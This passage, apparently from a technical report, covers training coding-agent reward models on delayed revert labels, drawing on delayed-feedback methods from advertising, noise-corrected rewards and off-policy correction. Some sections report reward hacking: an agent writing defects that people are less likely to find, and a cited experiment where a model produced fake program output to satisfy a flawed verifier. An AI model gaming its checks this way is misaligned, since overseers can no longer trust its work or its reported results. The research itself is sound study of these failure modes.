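| ImplicitRM without learning c(x) | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

On the first two datasets, most of the improvement over treating missing copies as dissatisfaction comes from the non-negative loss. Wang and colleagues also trained chatbots with several of the reward models and had another language model judge the safety of the chatbots' answers. On the HarmBench safety test, a Qwen2.5 model scored 0.838 when trained with the simplest reward model, 0.906 with the best competing method and 0.926 with ImplicitRM.

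The datasets contain explicit ratings from people or a language model, however, and Wang and colleagues simulated all the copying. They split the ratings into satisfied and dissatisfied at the median, then drew T at random. Satisfied users always acted, and dissatisfied users acted half the time. A further random adjustment then set the share of satisfied users whose copies appeared in the log.

The derivation assumes that, for a given answer, whether a user acts is independent of whether they are satisfied, but in the simulation it depends directly on satisfaction. The simulation also seems to give every satisfied user the same chance of copying the answer, which is Elkan and Noto's random-labelling assumption that ImplicitRM is meant to relax. The results are good evidence that treating a missing copy as dissatisfaction is a mistake, but little evidence of how well the method handles labels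 that depend on an answer's content.

The method's guarantee is also limited, because Wang and colleagues' proof that the objective is unbiased assumes the group probabilities are already correct. The log depends only on the product of p(x) and c(x), so the two models would fit the copies equally well if they were swapped. For commits, follow-up could distinguish the two models, but a developer would still need to test that on real reverts.

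### When the recorded event is a failure

A revert signals failure, whereas a copy or a demonstration signals success, but the algebra is the same with the labels swapped. The practical effects of a mistake are less symmetrical. Xu and Denil include the version for known failures among their ideas for future work but did not test it.

Treating every uncopied answer as bad gives too little reward to good answers that nobody copied, so the agent fails to learn from some of them. If a developer instead treats every unreverted commit as correct, commits with hidden defects get too much reward, and the agent learns to repeat those defects.

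A coding agent trained on reverts can also raise its reward by writing defects that people are less likely to discover. Similarly, a chatbot trained on whether users copy its answers can raise its reward by writing answers that are more likely to be copied, whether or not they are better. A reward model with an outdated discovery probability c would score the fall in reverts as an improvement, so the developer has to re-estimate c as well as the defect share when the policy changes.

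Confirmed examples of the missing class would help in both settings. Xu and Denil suggest a loss that combines known successes, known failures and unlabelled data. Commits that auditors have found correct could serve as the known successes when training a coding agent.

The timing also differs, because a user usually copies an answer soon after reading it or not at all, while a team can revert a commit months after the reward model has trained on it as unlabelled.

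## Correcting labels that arrive late

When a team reverts a commit on day 40, the reward model may already have trained on it as correct. The delay before a commit's true label arrives is called its verification latency. For a correct commit this delay never ends, so the developer has to choose a day to stop waiting.

Waiting makes the labels more reliable but the data older. Age matters more when the patterns in the data change quickly. Sahar and colleagues cite a study of two large open-source systems in which defect predictors typically lost their predictive power after a year, so waiting a few months is acceptable there. Advertising changes much faster, and at Twitter, Ktena and colleagues found that delaying model updates by even five minutes could seriously harm performance. A reward model for code probably falls somewhere in between, because Cursor can replace its agent every five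 hours, but a new checkpoint is likely to make many of the same mistakes as the last one.

### The 90-day wait

Sahar and colleagues wait 90 days before labelling a commit clean. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (Chitsazian, Sedighian Kashi and Nikanjam, 2023) quotes the measurements by Cabral and colleagues that this figure is based on. Defects took between one day and more than 11 years to discover, and the median was typically close to 90 days or lower. Cabral and colleagues considered 90 days a good compromise between labelling commits correctly and avoiding concept drift, a change over time in the patterns a model has learned.

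If the median delay before discovery is 90 days, half the discoveries come after a 90-day wait has ended. With 200 defective commits among 1,000, a team would have found 100 by then, and 100 of its 900 clean labels would be wrong. The running example has a shorter median of 62 days, so only 74 of its 874 clean labels are wrong. The true median may also be longer than the measured one, because nobody can measure the delay of a defect that is still hidden.

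Chitsazian and colleagues allow for the delay by leaving a gap between their training and test data. They found that 100 commits in their data spanned about 90 days or more, but a gap counted in commits could be far too short in a busy project. Their largest project, Nova, has 49,913 commits since May 2010, so 100 consecutive commits would cover little more than a week.

Sahar and colleagues report that Tan and colleagues found that ignoring the delay can also produce false estimates of a model's performance. A researcher who replays an old project has its whole history and could train a model "as of day 90" on all 200 defective commits. A team working at the time would have known about only 126 of them, so the researcher's model would learn from defects that nobody had found yet.

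For security vulnerabilities, 90 days is far too short. In *One Strategy Does Not Fit All*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the time between the commits that introduced vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and the commits that fixed them. Less than 3% of the fixes came within a month, 32% within a year and 72% within five years. They therefore used Linux commits from 2020 and 2021 to give vulnerabilities about five years to surface, although commits from the end of 2021 have had less time. Their OpenSSL data run up to October 2025, and the latest fifth serves as the test set, so some of the test commits labeled safe probably contain vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet.

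A label that arrives late can still be attached to the wrong commit. Tran and colleagues mainly studied how to find the commit that made a fix necessary. They combined different ways of identifying fixes with different ways of tracing each fix to its cause, which produced 28 datasets, and trained 840 models on them. In OpenSSL, two automated methods that use the same information had only 16 fixes in common, while 113 were found only by the first and 145 only by the second. Models trained on manually identified fixes were best at classifying commits and those trained on keyword matches were worst, but their average scores were only 0.047 and 0.036, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

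### Entering each example twice

Advertising companies have tested several ways to correct labels without a long wait. In advertising, the late event is a click or a purchase, and for commits it would be the discovery of a defect. Chapelle's model fits a curve to the delay. Most later methods use importance weights, which compare how often a label should occur with how often it occurs in the training data. Like Chapelle's model, they miss defects that nobody ever finds, so the calculations below assume that every defect is eventually found.

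Twitter's system trains on a continuous stream of data. Ktena and colleagues enter each advertisement into the stream immediately, labelled as not clicked, and enter a second copy labelled as clicked if a click follows. The first copy stays in the data. If a developer did this with commits, 1,000 merges would produce 1,000 rows labelled correct and eventually 200 more labelled defective. Defective rows would make up 16.7% of the stream, although 20% of the commits are defective. If p is the true share, the share b in the stream is

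b = p / (1 + p)

One correction is to train the model as usual and convert its prediction b to p = b/(1 − b), which turns 16.7% back into 20%. The other is to multiply the loss on defective rows by 1 + p and the loss on correct rows by (1 − p)(1 + p), where p is the model's current prediction. At p = 20%, the weights are 1.2 and 0.96 and the weighted totals are 240 and 960, so the defective share is again 20%.

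Neither correction requires an estimate of the delay, but both require the second copies to have arrived. On day 90 only 126 have arrived, so the conversion gives 12.6%, which is just the observed revert rate. In a stream that has run for years, second copies of old examples make up for the missing copies of new ones, provided that old and new examples have the same p. A coding agent's latest checkpoint has no old commits, so it would again look better than it is if the model can distinguish its code from that of earlier checkpoints.

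In a week-long live test at Twitter, the weights raised revenue per thousand requests by 55% over ordinary training, and the conversion raised it by 54%. The unbiased positive-unlabeled loss had done well on stored data but became unstable after two days in the live test. On Criteo's public data, neither correction did significantly better than ordinary training.

Duplicating only the examples with an event also changes the mix of examples. Suppose 200 of 1,000 commits contain date calculations, and half of those 200 are defective. Commits with date calculations then produce 300 of the 1,200 rows, so their share rises from 20% to 25%. Gu, Sheng and colleagues (2021), in *Real Negatives Matter*, fixed this at Alibaba with a method called Defer. It adds each click to the training data after a short wait and again once its outcome is final, whether or not the click led to a purchase. Each example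 then has two rows, so commits with date calculations would make up 400 of 2,000 rows, or 20%.

Under Defer, the only wrong label is on the first row of an example whose event comes after the short wait. Let d be the chance of such a late event, which a separate classifier has to estimate. The share of rows with an event is then p − d/2, and the weights are:

- p / (p − d/2) for rows with an event
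- (1 − p) / (1 − p + d/2) for rows without one

If a developer first entered commits on day 14, d would be 17.1% and defective commits would make up 11.4% of the rows. Weighting the defective rows by 1.75 and the others by 0.90 would restore the defective share to 20%.

Gu and colleagues compared several methods with a model that received no updates and an ideal one trained on final labels. On Criteo's data, Defer closed 90% of the gap in AUC between the two, and Twitter's weights closed 77%. A model updated with labels assigned after 15 minutes and never corrected had an AUC of 0.799, below the 0.808 of the model with no updates. On Alibaba's data, where more of the purchases came within 15 minutes, the uncorrected updates helped. In a live test, Defer raised the conversion rate by 8.5% over a model without continuous updates, so some of that gain may come from fresher data.

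Defer is hard to apply to commits because there is no day on which a commit's outcome becomes final. A click's outcome does become final at Alibaba, which credits a click only with purchases made within a fixed period, such as one or seven days. A developer who treated commits as final on day 90 would enter the 74 hidden defects a second time as correct.

### Estimating the hidden events first

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction* that these weights are the same for an example still waiting for its event and one that will never have an event. DEFUSE, another Alibaba method, addresses this by first estimating z, the chance that an example without an event so far will have one later. It then counts the example partly as an event and partly as a non-event, with a different weight for each part. On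 day 14 of the running example, z averages 17.6%, the defective share among standing commits.

DEFUSE has to estimate both z and d. In the main version, only examples with a late event get a second row. If the estimates are right and the first entry is on day 14, the rows are:

| Kind of row | Rows | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverted by day 14 | 29 | 1.171 | 34 |
| Reverted later, first row | 171 | 0.171 | 29 |
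| Reverted later, second row | 171 | 1 | 171 |
| Correct | 800 | 1.171 | 937 |

The weights of a late revert's two rows add up to 1.171, so every commit has the same total weight. Defective commits account for 234 of the total weight of 1,171, or 20%.

On Criteo's data, DEFUSE closed 52% of the performance gap between a model with no updates and one trained on final labels, compared with 46% for the best earlier method and 39% for Defer. It would have closed 62% if it had known exactly which examples labeled negative would later turn positive. Defer's developers had reported closing 90% of the gap on the same dataset. One reason for the difference may be that the model without updates performed better in the DEFUSE experiment, which left a smaller and perhaps harder gap to close. In a live test, a variant of DEFUSE raised the conversion rate by 2.28%.

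### Retraining on stored examples

Second copies are useful when a company has too much data to store and revisit. A developer with a few hundred thousand commits can instead rebuild the training set every night with the latest labels, so that each commit appears once. Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, designed their weights for this kind of retraining:

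- 1/c for an example whose event has occurred, where c is the chance that the event would have occurred by now
- 1 − w for an example without an event so far, where w is the chance that one is still to come

On day 90, each of the 126 reverted commits would count as 1.58 commits and each of the 874 unreverted ones as 0.916. The weighted totals are about 200 and 800, so the weights restore the final label counts without changing the mix of commits.

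To estimate c and w, Yasui and colleagues pretend they collected the data some days earlier, at what they call a counterfactual deadline. They discard everything newer and check which outcomes changed between the two dates. They then train one classifier to predict which known events had already occurred by the earlier date, and another to predict which apparent non-events later changed. The weights are right only if nearly all late events arrive between the two dates.

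On Criteo's data, the weights gave a log loss of 0.393, compared with 0.399 for Chapelle's model and 0.408 without any correction (lower is better). Training took about two hours instead of 140. In a 14-day live test, the corrected model produced 31% more conversions with 28% more spending, and the cost per conversion did not change significantly. The uncorrected model had underestimated the chance of a purchase and bid too little, so the correction mainly led the company to buy more advertising.

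Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* that such weights reduce the influence of an example whose event hasn't been observed yet, but never count it as an event. Similar examples with known events have to compensate, and a new kind of example may have none. Their method, ULC, trains an auxiliary model to predict w and uses the prediction as a partial label, much as ImplicitRM does for answers that nobody copied, but ULC learns these probabilities from how labels change over time. On day 90, an average standing commit would count as 8.4% defective and 91.6% correct. The researchers prove that the expected loss equals the loss under final labels if the predictions of w are correct.

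ULC also uses a counterfactual deadline to train the auxiliary model. This leaves the auxiliary model with only part of the data, so ULC gives it the main model's learned representation of the examples and then retrains both models. ULC consistently did better than earlier methods in tests on public and private data. Its developers acknowledge that the auxiliary model has delayed labels too, since an event after the real deadline is labeled as no event.

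This problem would be much worse for commits. Suppose the two deadlines in the running example are 30 days apart. Teams revert 5.7% of commits within 30 days, so the auxiliary model would learn that a newly merged commit has a 5.7% chance of being defective, when the correct figure is 20%. With 180 days between the deadlines, it would learn 17.3%, but from much older code. Even in 30 days, Cursor could release 144 checkpoints.

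### One commit reverted on day 40

Suppose a team merges an ordinary commit with a 20% chance of being defective and reverts it on day 40. The table shows how three of the methods treat this commit, assuming that each has the correct values for the running example.

| Day | Twitter's weights | Feedback-shift weights (Yasui and colleagues) | Partial labels (ULC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct, weight 0.96 | Correct, weight 0.80 | 20% defective |
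| 30 | No change | Correct, weight 0.85 | 15.2% defective |
| 40 | Second row added: defective, weight 1.2 | Defective, weight 2.79 | 100% defective |
| 90 | No change | Defective, weight 1.58 | 100% defective |

Twitter's method leaves the wrong row in the stream, so this commit counts as defective with a weight of 1.2 and as correct with a weight of 0.96. The share of defective commits is still right across all commits.

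The feedback-shift method replaces the commit's label on day 40. The commit then counts as 2.79 defective commits because only 36% of defects are found that early. Its weight falls as more defects are found. A few early reverts can therefore strongly influence the model, including any that the team made for reasons unrelated to a defect.

With partial labels, each commit always counts once, and a revert makes its label final. That makes ULC the easiest of the three to use for a reward model, if the developer can estimate w. None of these corrections undoes what the policy learned from the earlier score.

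### Hours in advertising, months in software

The advertising results come from data in which most labels arrive quickly. The table compares the share of events that have occurred by a given time, using conversion figures from the DEFUSE experiments and Linux figures from Tran and colleagues.

| Time since click or merge | Purchases, Taobao | Conversions, Criteo | Discoveries, running example | Vulnerabilities fixed, Linux |
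|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 61% | 42% | About 0% | – |
| 1 day | 78% | 61% | 1.1% | – |
| 1 week | 91% | 81% | 7.5% | 0.25% |
| 1 month | 100% | 100% | 28% | 2.8% |
| 1 year | – | – | 98% | 32% |
| 5 years | – | – | 100% | 72% |

Both advertising columns reach 100% because the datasets don't count conversions after 30 days. The Linux column covers only fixed vulnerabilities, so the share of all vulnerabilities fixed by each date is lower than the column's figures.

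The DEFUSE experiments give some idea of how much harm longer delays could do. Chen, Jin and colleagues tested the methods on Criteo's data twice, once counting conversions within 30 days and once counting only those within a day.

| Method | Gap closed, 1-day limit | Gap closed, 30-day limit |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's weights | 33% | 36% |
| Defer | 94% | 39% |
| DEFUSE | 95% | 52% |

The two best methods under the short limit lost much of their advantage under the long one. Defer's second copies were 30 days old when they entered the stream, and the developers of rival methods think this delay explains the drop. Defects take even longer to appear, so these methods will probably recover less of what is missing than they do in advertising.

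Commits are also scarcer. Twitter trained on 668 million examples, while the running example has 126 reverts after 90 days. An auxiliary model for w would have to learn from the few commits whose labels changed between two dates. With so little data, a simple discovery curve for each broad type of code may work better than a neural network.

### A backtest on old repositories

A developer can test these corrections on old projects before using any of them for rewards. The idea is the same as the counterfactual deadline, but with years between the two dates:

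1. Choose commits that teams merged at least five years ago, in repositories that people still use and maintain.
2. For each commit, hide everything that anyone recorded more than 30 days after the merge, including reverts, fixes, bug reports and later edits to those reports.
3. Train each correction method only on what the project had recorded by that day.
4. Use each method to estimate the chance that each commit standing on day 30 is defective.
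5. Restore the later history and compare the estimates with the defects that people have found since.
6. Repeat the test with other merge dates and with cuts at 14 and 90 days.

In the running example, 943 commits have not been reverted by day 30, and people later find defects in 143 of them. A simple score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a defect and 0 otherwise.

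| Estimate for standing commits on day 30 | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| All correct (0%) | 0.152 |
| 15.2% for every commit | 0.129 |
| 41.7% with date calculations, 9.3% without | 0.113 |
| 30.4% for every commit | 0.152 |

The last row shows the risk of correcting too much. Giving every commit twice the true chance of a defect is exactly as bad by this measure as calling them all correct. A correction that works in advertising could easily overestimate the chance of a defect in commits if it used the wrong discovery curve.

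The developer should also check whether the corrected labels rank groups of commits correctly, because the labels are often used to compare two policies. Groups of human contributors could stand in for the policies. If one group leaves more defects than another according to the day-30 estimates, the later history should usually show the same ranking.

Falessi and colleagues' study of Apache projects already had the early and late labels that such a test needs, so a developer could add the methods from advertising to that design.

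A good result would show only that a method can predict which defects people will find, so the developer would still need an audit to find the rest. People also wrote most of the old code, and defects in an agent's code may surface at a different rate. The agent-written lines in Xia and Miller's study date from May 2025 at the earliest, so a backtest on code of that age can compare day 30 with little more than a year of later history. Of the Linux kernel vulnerabilities fixed so far, only about a third were found and fixed within a year.

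## Turning an uncertain label into a reward

Even with a well-tested estimate of how likely a commit is to be defective, the developer must decide how much to reward the agent. Suppose a commit has gone 30 days without being reverted and has a 15.2% chance of being defective. The developer could give the full reward, give 0.848 of it, give some reward now and adjust it later, or give none until the commit is older.

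### Four reward designs

The simplest design withholds the reward until every commit reaches the same age, τ:

r = 1 if the commit is standing at τ, and r = 0 if the team has reverted it

This is the simple label again. Its average reward is 1 − πF(τ), which exceeds the true share of correct commits by π(1 − F(τ)).

A developer can instead pay the estimated probability that the commit is correct:

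r = 1 − w(x, t) if the commit is standing at follow-up t, and r = 0 if the team has reverted it

Here w(x, t) is the chance that a standing commit with features x is defective. If the estimates are right, the average reward equals the true share of correct commits at any t, even on the day of the merge. But an error in the assumed defect share changes the average reward by almost as much. If the developer assumed that 10% of the running example's commits were defective instead of 20%, the average reward on day 30 would be 0.874 instead of 0.800.

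Another option is to train a reward model to predict I(τ | x), the chance that someone will record a defect in such a commit within τ days of its merge:

r = 1 − I(τ | x)

The model learns from old commits and scores new ones immediately. It predicts outcomes over the same horizon, τ, for every commit, so young commits gain no advantage from having had less time to be reverted. It doesn't count defects that surface after τ, so its average score has the same error as the average label obtained by waiting until τ.

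The developer can also give a provisional reward of 1 at the merge and subtract 1 if the change is later reverted. The total is the same as under the fixed horizon, but the agent may receive the correction months after the initial reward.

The table compares the designs using the earlier split, in which 50% of commits with date calculations and 12.5% of all others are defective. The last column shows how much higher the average reward is for correct commits than for defective ones.

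| Design | Wait | Average reward | Standard deviation | Correct minus defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon of 90 days | 90 days | 0.874 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Estimated probability on day 30 | 30 days | 0.800 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Predicted defects by day 90 | None for a new commit | 0.874 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Provisional reward, at merge | None | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Provisional reward, by day 90 | Up to 90 days | 0.874 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
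| True state, if anyone knew it | – | 0.800 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

A reward with a low standard deviation can give the agent little to learn from. The provisional reward's standard deviation is zero at the merge because every commit earns the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from it. The reward model's scores also vary little, because the model detects only whether a commit contains date calculations and can't distinguish a sound commit from a faulty one. A model that analyzed the code better could widen the gap in scores to as much as 0.63.

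Developers already train reward models for coding agents, but on other labels. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes one that takes the full record of an attempt as input and outputs YES or NO for whether the agent solved the task. The reward is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. A developer could keep this design and change the question to whether the commit will go 90 days without a recorded defect. Commits younger than 90 days can still contribute to the training data through the censoring weights described earlier.

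Training on pairs is another way to use young commits. *CACSurv* (2026) trains a language model to rank cancer patients by survival, and rewards it only for pairs whose order is known. A patient who died in month 3 can be compared with one still alive in month 5, but not with one whom doctors lost track of in month 2. Among the five commits used to illustrate Kaplan–Meier, six of the ten possible pairs have a known order. Training on such pairs would teach a reward model which commits teams revert sooner, though a ranking alone doesn't give the probability of a defect.

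### A reward corrected for hidden defects

A developer who knows F(t) can correct the reward without estimating how many commits are defective. Let R* be the reward based on a commit's true state, equal to 1 for a correct commit and 0 for a defective one. Let r be the reward under the simple label, and let ρ = 1 − F(t) be the probability that a defective commit has not yet been reverted.

If nobody reverts correct commits, a correct commit always has r = 1, and a defective one has r = 1 with probability ρ. Both cases fit one equation:

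E[r | R*] = ρ + (1 − ρ)R*

Solving for R* gives the noise-corrected reward:

r̂ = (r − ρ)/(1 − ρ)

On day 30, a defective commit has a 71.7% chance of still being unreverted (ρ = 0.717) and a 28.3% chance of having been reverted. An unreverted commit gets a reward of 1, and a reverted one gets −0.717/0.283, or about −2.5, so the expected reward for a defective commit is zero. Across all 1,000 commits, the average reward is 0.8, which is the true share of sound commits.

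The correction makes the average reward right by increasing the penalty on the few known defects to account for all the hidden ones. If the developer applies it earlier, fewer defects are known, so each one gets a larger penalty.

| Follow-up | Reward for a reverted commit | Standard deviation | Commits needed, compared with knowing the true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | −5.9 | 1.16 | 8.4 times as many |
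| 30 days | −2.5 | 0.82 | 4.2 times as many |
| 90 days | −0.6 | 0.53 | 1.7 times as many |
| 180 days | −0.2 | 0.44 | 1.2 times as many |

A large penalty is also dangerous when teams revert sound code. If a team reverts 3% of its correct commits by day 14, the average corrected reward for a correct commit falls from 1 to 0.79. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give a general formula that allows for such mistakes:

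r̂ = (r − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

Here ρ₀ is the chance that bad work receives the reward, and ρ₁ is the chance that good work does not. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) had earlier adapted this kind of correction from research on mislabelled data for use in reinforcement learning.

The correction also requires an accurate discovery curve. If the developer uses F̂ when the true discovery probability is F, a defective commit receives an average reward of 1 − F/F̂ instead of zero. For example, if the developer assumes that defects take 90 days to discover on average but they take 180, a defective commit would receive an average reward of 0.48 on day 14.

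Cai and colleagues also derive a correction that needs only ρ₁. It multiplies the update for each piece of work by ρ₁ − 1 if the work earned no reward and by ρ₁ if it did. If no commits are reverted by mistake, ρ₁ is zero, so the agent learns to make reverted commits less likely and learns nothing directly from standing ones. The average update points in the same direction as it would with true labels, but is only F(t) times as large. The developer doesn't need to know F(t), provided it is the same for every commit.

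### Equal follow-up cancels out

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with an advantage above zero more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four attempts all became commits, and after 30 days the team has reverted one of them.

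| | Three standing commits | Reverted commit |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reward | 1 | 0 |
| Corrected reward | 1 | −2.53 |
| Advantage from simple reward | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Advantage from corrected reward | 0.58 | −1.73 |

If ρ is the same for every commit, the correction has no effect, because it only shifts and scales the rewards and the normalisation undoes both. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, and Cai and colleagues both identify this problem. Cai and colleagues apply their corrections after the normalisation, while El Mansouri and colleagues divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards.

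A developer who only compares commits with equal follow-up and use doesn't need to estimate F(t), because it cancels. Hidden defects still weaken the signal, but they don't bias the comparison towards either commit.

Unequal follow-up biases the reward toward newer commits. In the earlier mix, half the commits are 14 days old and half are 180 days old, and 20% of each group are defective. Under the simple label, the young commits receive an average reward of 0.971 and the old ones 0.827. After normalisation, their average advantages are 0.24 and −0.24, although the two groups are equally good. Training would therefore reinforce whatever distinguishes the young commits.

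Correcting each commit with its own ρ brings both averages back to 0.8. Normalisation can't undo this because the correction changes old and young commits by different amounts. Judging every commit by its first 14 days, as with policies A and B, would also work, but it would discard 144 later reverts for every 1,000 old commits.

Observing all code for the same number of days is not enough if some defects are easier to notice than others. In the earlier example, teams discovered 70% of the defects that crash the program by day 90, but only 10% of those that give a wrong result. If 20% of each kind of code were defective, code whose defects cause crashes would earn an average reward of 0.86, while code whose defects give wrong results would earn 0.98.

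### One merged candidate per task

Comparing attempts at the same task would largely solve the problem of unequal use, since they would all go into the same part of the same project. But a team usually merges only one of them. If the policy makes eight attempts and the team merges one, the other seven have no later history, and the merged attempt, alone in its group, always has an advantage of zero.

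Even if a team could run all eight attempts in separate copies of the project, early reverts would seldom distinguish them. If 20% of attempts are defective, there is a 79% chance that the team would have reverted none of the eight by day 14, so all eight would have the same label. That chance falls to 34% by day 90. With true labels, there would be a 17% chance that none of the eight was labeled defective.

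A developer could compare merged commits from different tasks, but the tasks vary in difficulty and their code gets different amounts of use. A reward model avoids these differences by scoring all eight attempts at the same task. However, it must then judge changes that reviewers would have rejected, after learning only from changes they accepted. Tests and review comments can help with those changes, because many of the worst attempts fail before hidden defects matter.

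### Experiments with imperfect verifiers

Researchers have tested how well agents learn from faulty rewards, mostly on mathematics and short programming tasks. A verifier, such as a set of tests or another model, determines whether each answer earns a reward. For commits that have not been reverted, the most important verifier error is accepting a wrong answer.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that with random mistakes the direction of learning depends on a single number:

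J = share of correct answers rewarded − share of wrong answers rewarded

The policy improves if J is positive and gets worse if J is negative. If no commits are reverted by mistake, J = 1 − (1 − F(t)) = F(t), so even an early label should push the policy in the right direction. According to the theory, training a policy with a 20% defect share on 14-day labels would initially improve it at 34% of the speed that true labels would, and 90-day labels would raise this to 76%. Rad and colleagues confirmed that the direction changes at J = 0 by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial mistakes.

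In their basic model, mistakes slow learning without changing where it ends. But many developers also penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. El Mansouri and colleagues conclude that mistakes then weaken the signal relative to this penalty, so the policy settles at a lower accuracy however long training lasts.

Moderate random noise often does little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, flipped the test results for whole groups of attempts at random. With 20% of groups flipped, the final score was within one percentage point of training on clean results, although the 95% interval ran from a 2.9-point loss to a 1.8-point gain. Performance dropped substantially at 40%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that some of the evidence for this tolerance comes from random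 flips, whereas real verifiers usually follow fixed rules and repeat their mistakes.

Defects go undiscovered partly by luck, because no customer happens to trigger them in a given month, and partly because some kinds of bug stay hidden in every project.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) tested repeatable mistakes by training models on arithmetic with verifiers deliberately built to accept certain kinds of wrong answers. One verifier accepted any wrong answer that was close to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, and the model stopped improving. Another accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model trained with it learned to write fake program output containing an arbitrary number, and its true accuracy fell almost to zero. The verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict these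 outcomes.

A more realistic experiment found much less harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a replacement set (about 105 per task). The original tests accepted some wrong programs every time they appeared, much as a team might repeatedly miss the same kind of defect. In the main model, 48% of the suspect programs that earned a reward were wrong. Yet after 400 training steps, the models trained with the two test sets differed by only 0.2 percentage points on new tasks, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs had not grown.

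Zhang's result is the closest to the case of hidden defects, because the errors came from ordinary tests and the programs looked like honest attempts. But the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained for only 400 steps. Egashira and colleagues chose blind spots that a model could easily learn to use. An agent trained for months on reverts could match either result, depending on how easily it can learn which defects people miss.

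Corrections improved the results in most experiments. The table shows final accuracy in some of them.

| Experiment | Wrong answers accepted, correct ones rejected | No correction | Corrected | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, El Mansouri and colleagues | 10%, 20% | 69.4% | 71.2% | 74.3% |
| School mathematics, El Mansouri and colleagues | 40%, 50% | 48.4% | 56.3% | 74.3% |
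| Programming, El Mansouri and colleagues | 53%, 23% | 9.0% | 10.5% | – |
| Competition mathematics, Cai and colleagues | 20%, 5% or 45% depending on format | 17.6% | 31.2% | – |

The second row is encouraging because the correction recovered about a third of the lost accuracy even though J was only 0.10, lower than the 0.144 of a 14-day revert label. In the programming experiment, however, a second model gained only 0.13 points.

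The gains may also be less certain than they look. In one of El Mansouri and colleagues' GRPO experiments, correcting the reward without changing the normalisation lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.8%. They argue that this correction cancels out, so accuracy should barely have changed. The drop suggests that repeated runs can differ by several points by chance, which is more than the gain on programming tasks.

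These experiments also don't test the main problem for commits, which is unequal follow-up. Correcting for it requires a known error rate for each commit. Cai and colleagues did vary the error rate by answer format, but their formula corrects for an average rate. When all samples share one error rate, the correction mostly changes the size of each update, and Egashira and colleagues describe Cai's correction as effectively a change in learning rate.

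No published system appears to apply any of these corrections to reverts or defects recorded after a merge. *Self-Optimizing Agentic Systems*, a design proposal on a personal website, is the closest in subject. The proposed system would train agents on code quality and survival, and use additional early signals to cope with a 21-day delay. The proposal estimates what such a system could achieve but does not report a trained agent.

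### Labels that arrive 432 checkpoints late

At Cursor's pace of one checkpoint every five hours, a 90-day label arrives 432 checkpoints after the one that generated the code. Using that label to update the current policy directly would reward or penalize the policy for code it might no longer generate.

The usual remedy is off-policy correction. The developer multiplies each old example by an importance ratio:

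ratio = probability that the current policy writes this code / probability that the old policy wrote it

If the current policy is twice as likely to write a certain edit, the old example counts double. In theory, this makes the old data representative of the current policy. In practice, a few commits determine the whole update, because an edit's weight is the product of the probability ratios for its tokens. If the current policy is 1% more likely to write each of 1,000 tokens, the edit gets a weight of about 21,000, and if it is 1% less likely, the weight is about 1/23,000.

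*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) surveys methods that keep such weights under control, for instance by capping them or handling each token separately. These methods make training more stable but give up some of the correction. The old probabilities may also be missing, and *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) points out that the ratio's meaning becomes unclear without the old policy version. A developer who plans to use 90-day labels should therefore save each token's probability when the agent writes it.

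*COPC* (2026) shows that even with a perfect ratio, the estimated value of each step goes out of date. Suppose an old checkpoint made a sensible first edit and then ruined the function with a second one. The revert counts against both edits, although the current policy might have followed the first with a better second edit. COPC corrects the ratio and the estimated value together, and it improved results on mathematics and search tasks. It was designed for training systems that update the policy while other machines are still producing or queueing attempts, a delay far shorter than three months.

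Stale data can also make training unstable. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes work that traces the collapse of some GRPO runs to stale data, which introduces a bias that reinforces itself each round.

*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes under Censoring* (Kubota, Takahashi and Saito, 2026) handles stale data and unfinished follow-up together by combining importance ratios with censoring weights and a model of the outcome. With enough data, its most robust estimator is accurate if either the model of the old policy's choices or the model of the outcome is right. The paper tests it on simulations and public data, but not on code, where the old policy's choices are thousands of tokens long.

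Off-policy correction can adjust how much old examples count. It can't supply outcomes for code the old policy never wrote, reveal defects that nobody recorded, or predict how quickly people will find the current policy's defects.

A reward model makes better use of late labels because the link between code and defects probably changes more slowly than the policy. For example, a faulty leap-year calculation is wrong whichever checkpoint wrote it. The developer can train the reward model on commits from people and many old checkpoints, then use it to score the current policy's code. The policy then trains on its own fresh attempts without importance ratios, and only the reward model depends on old data.

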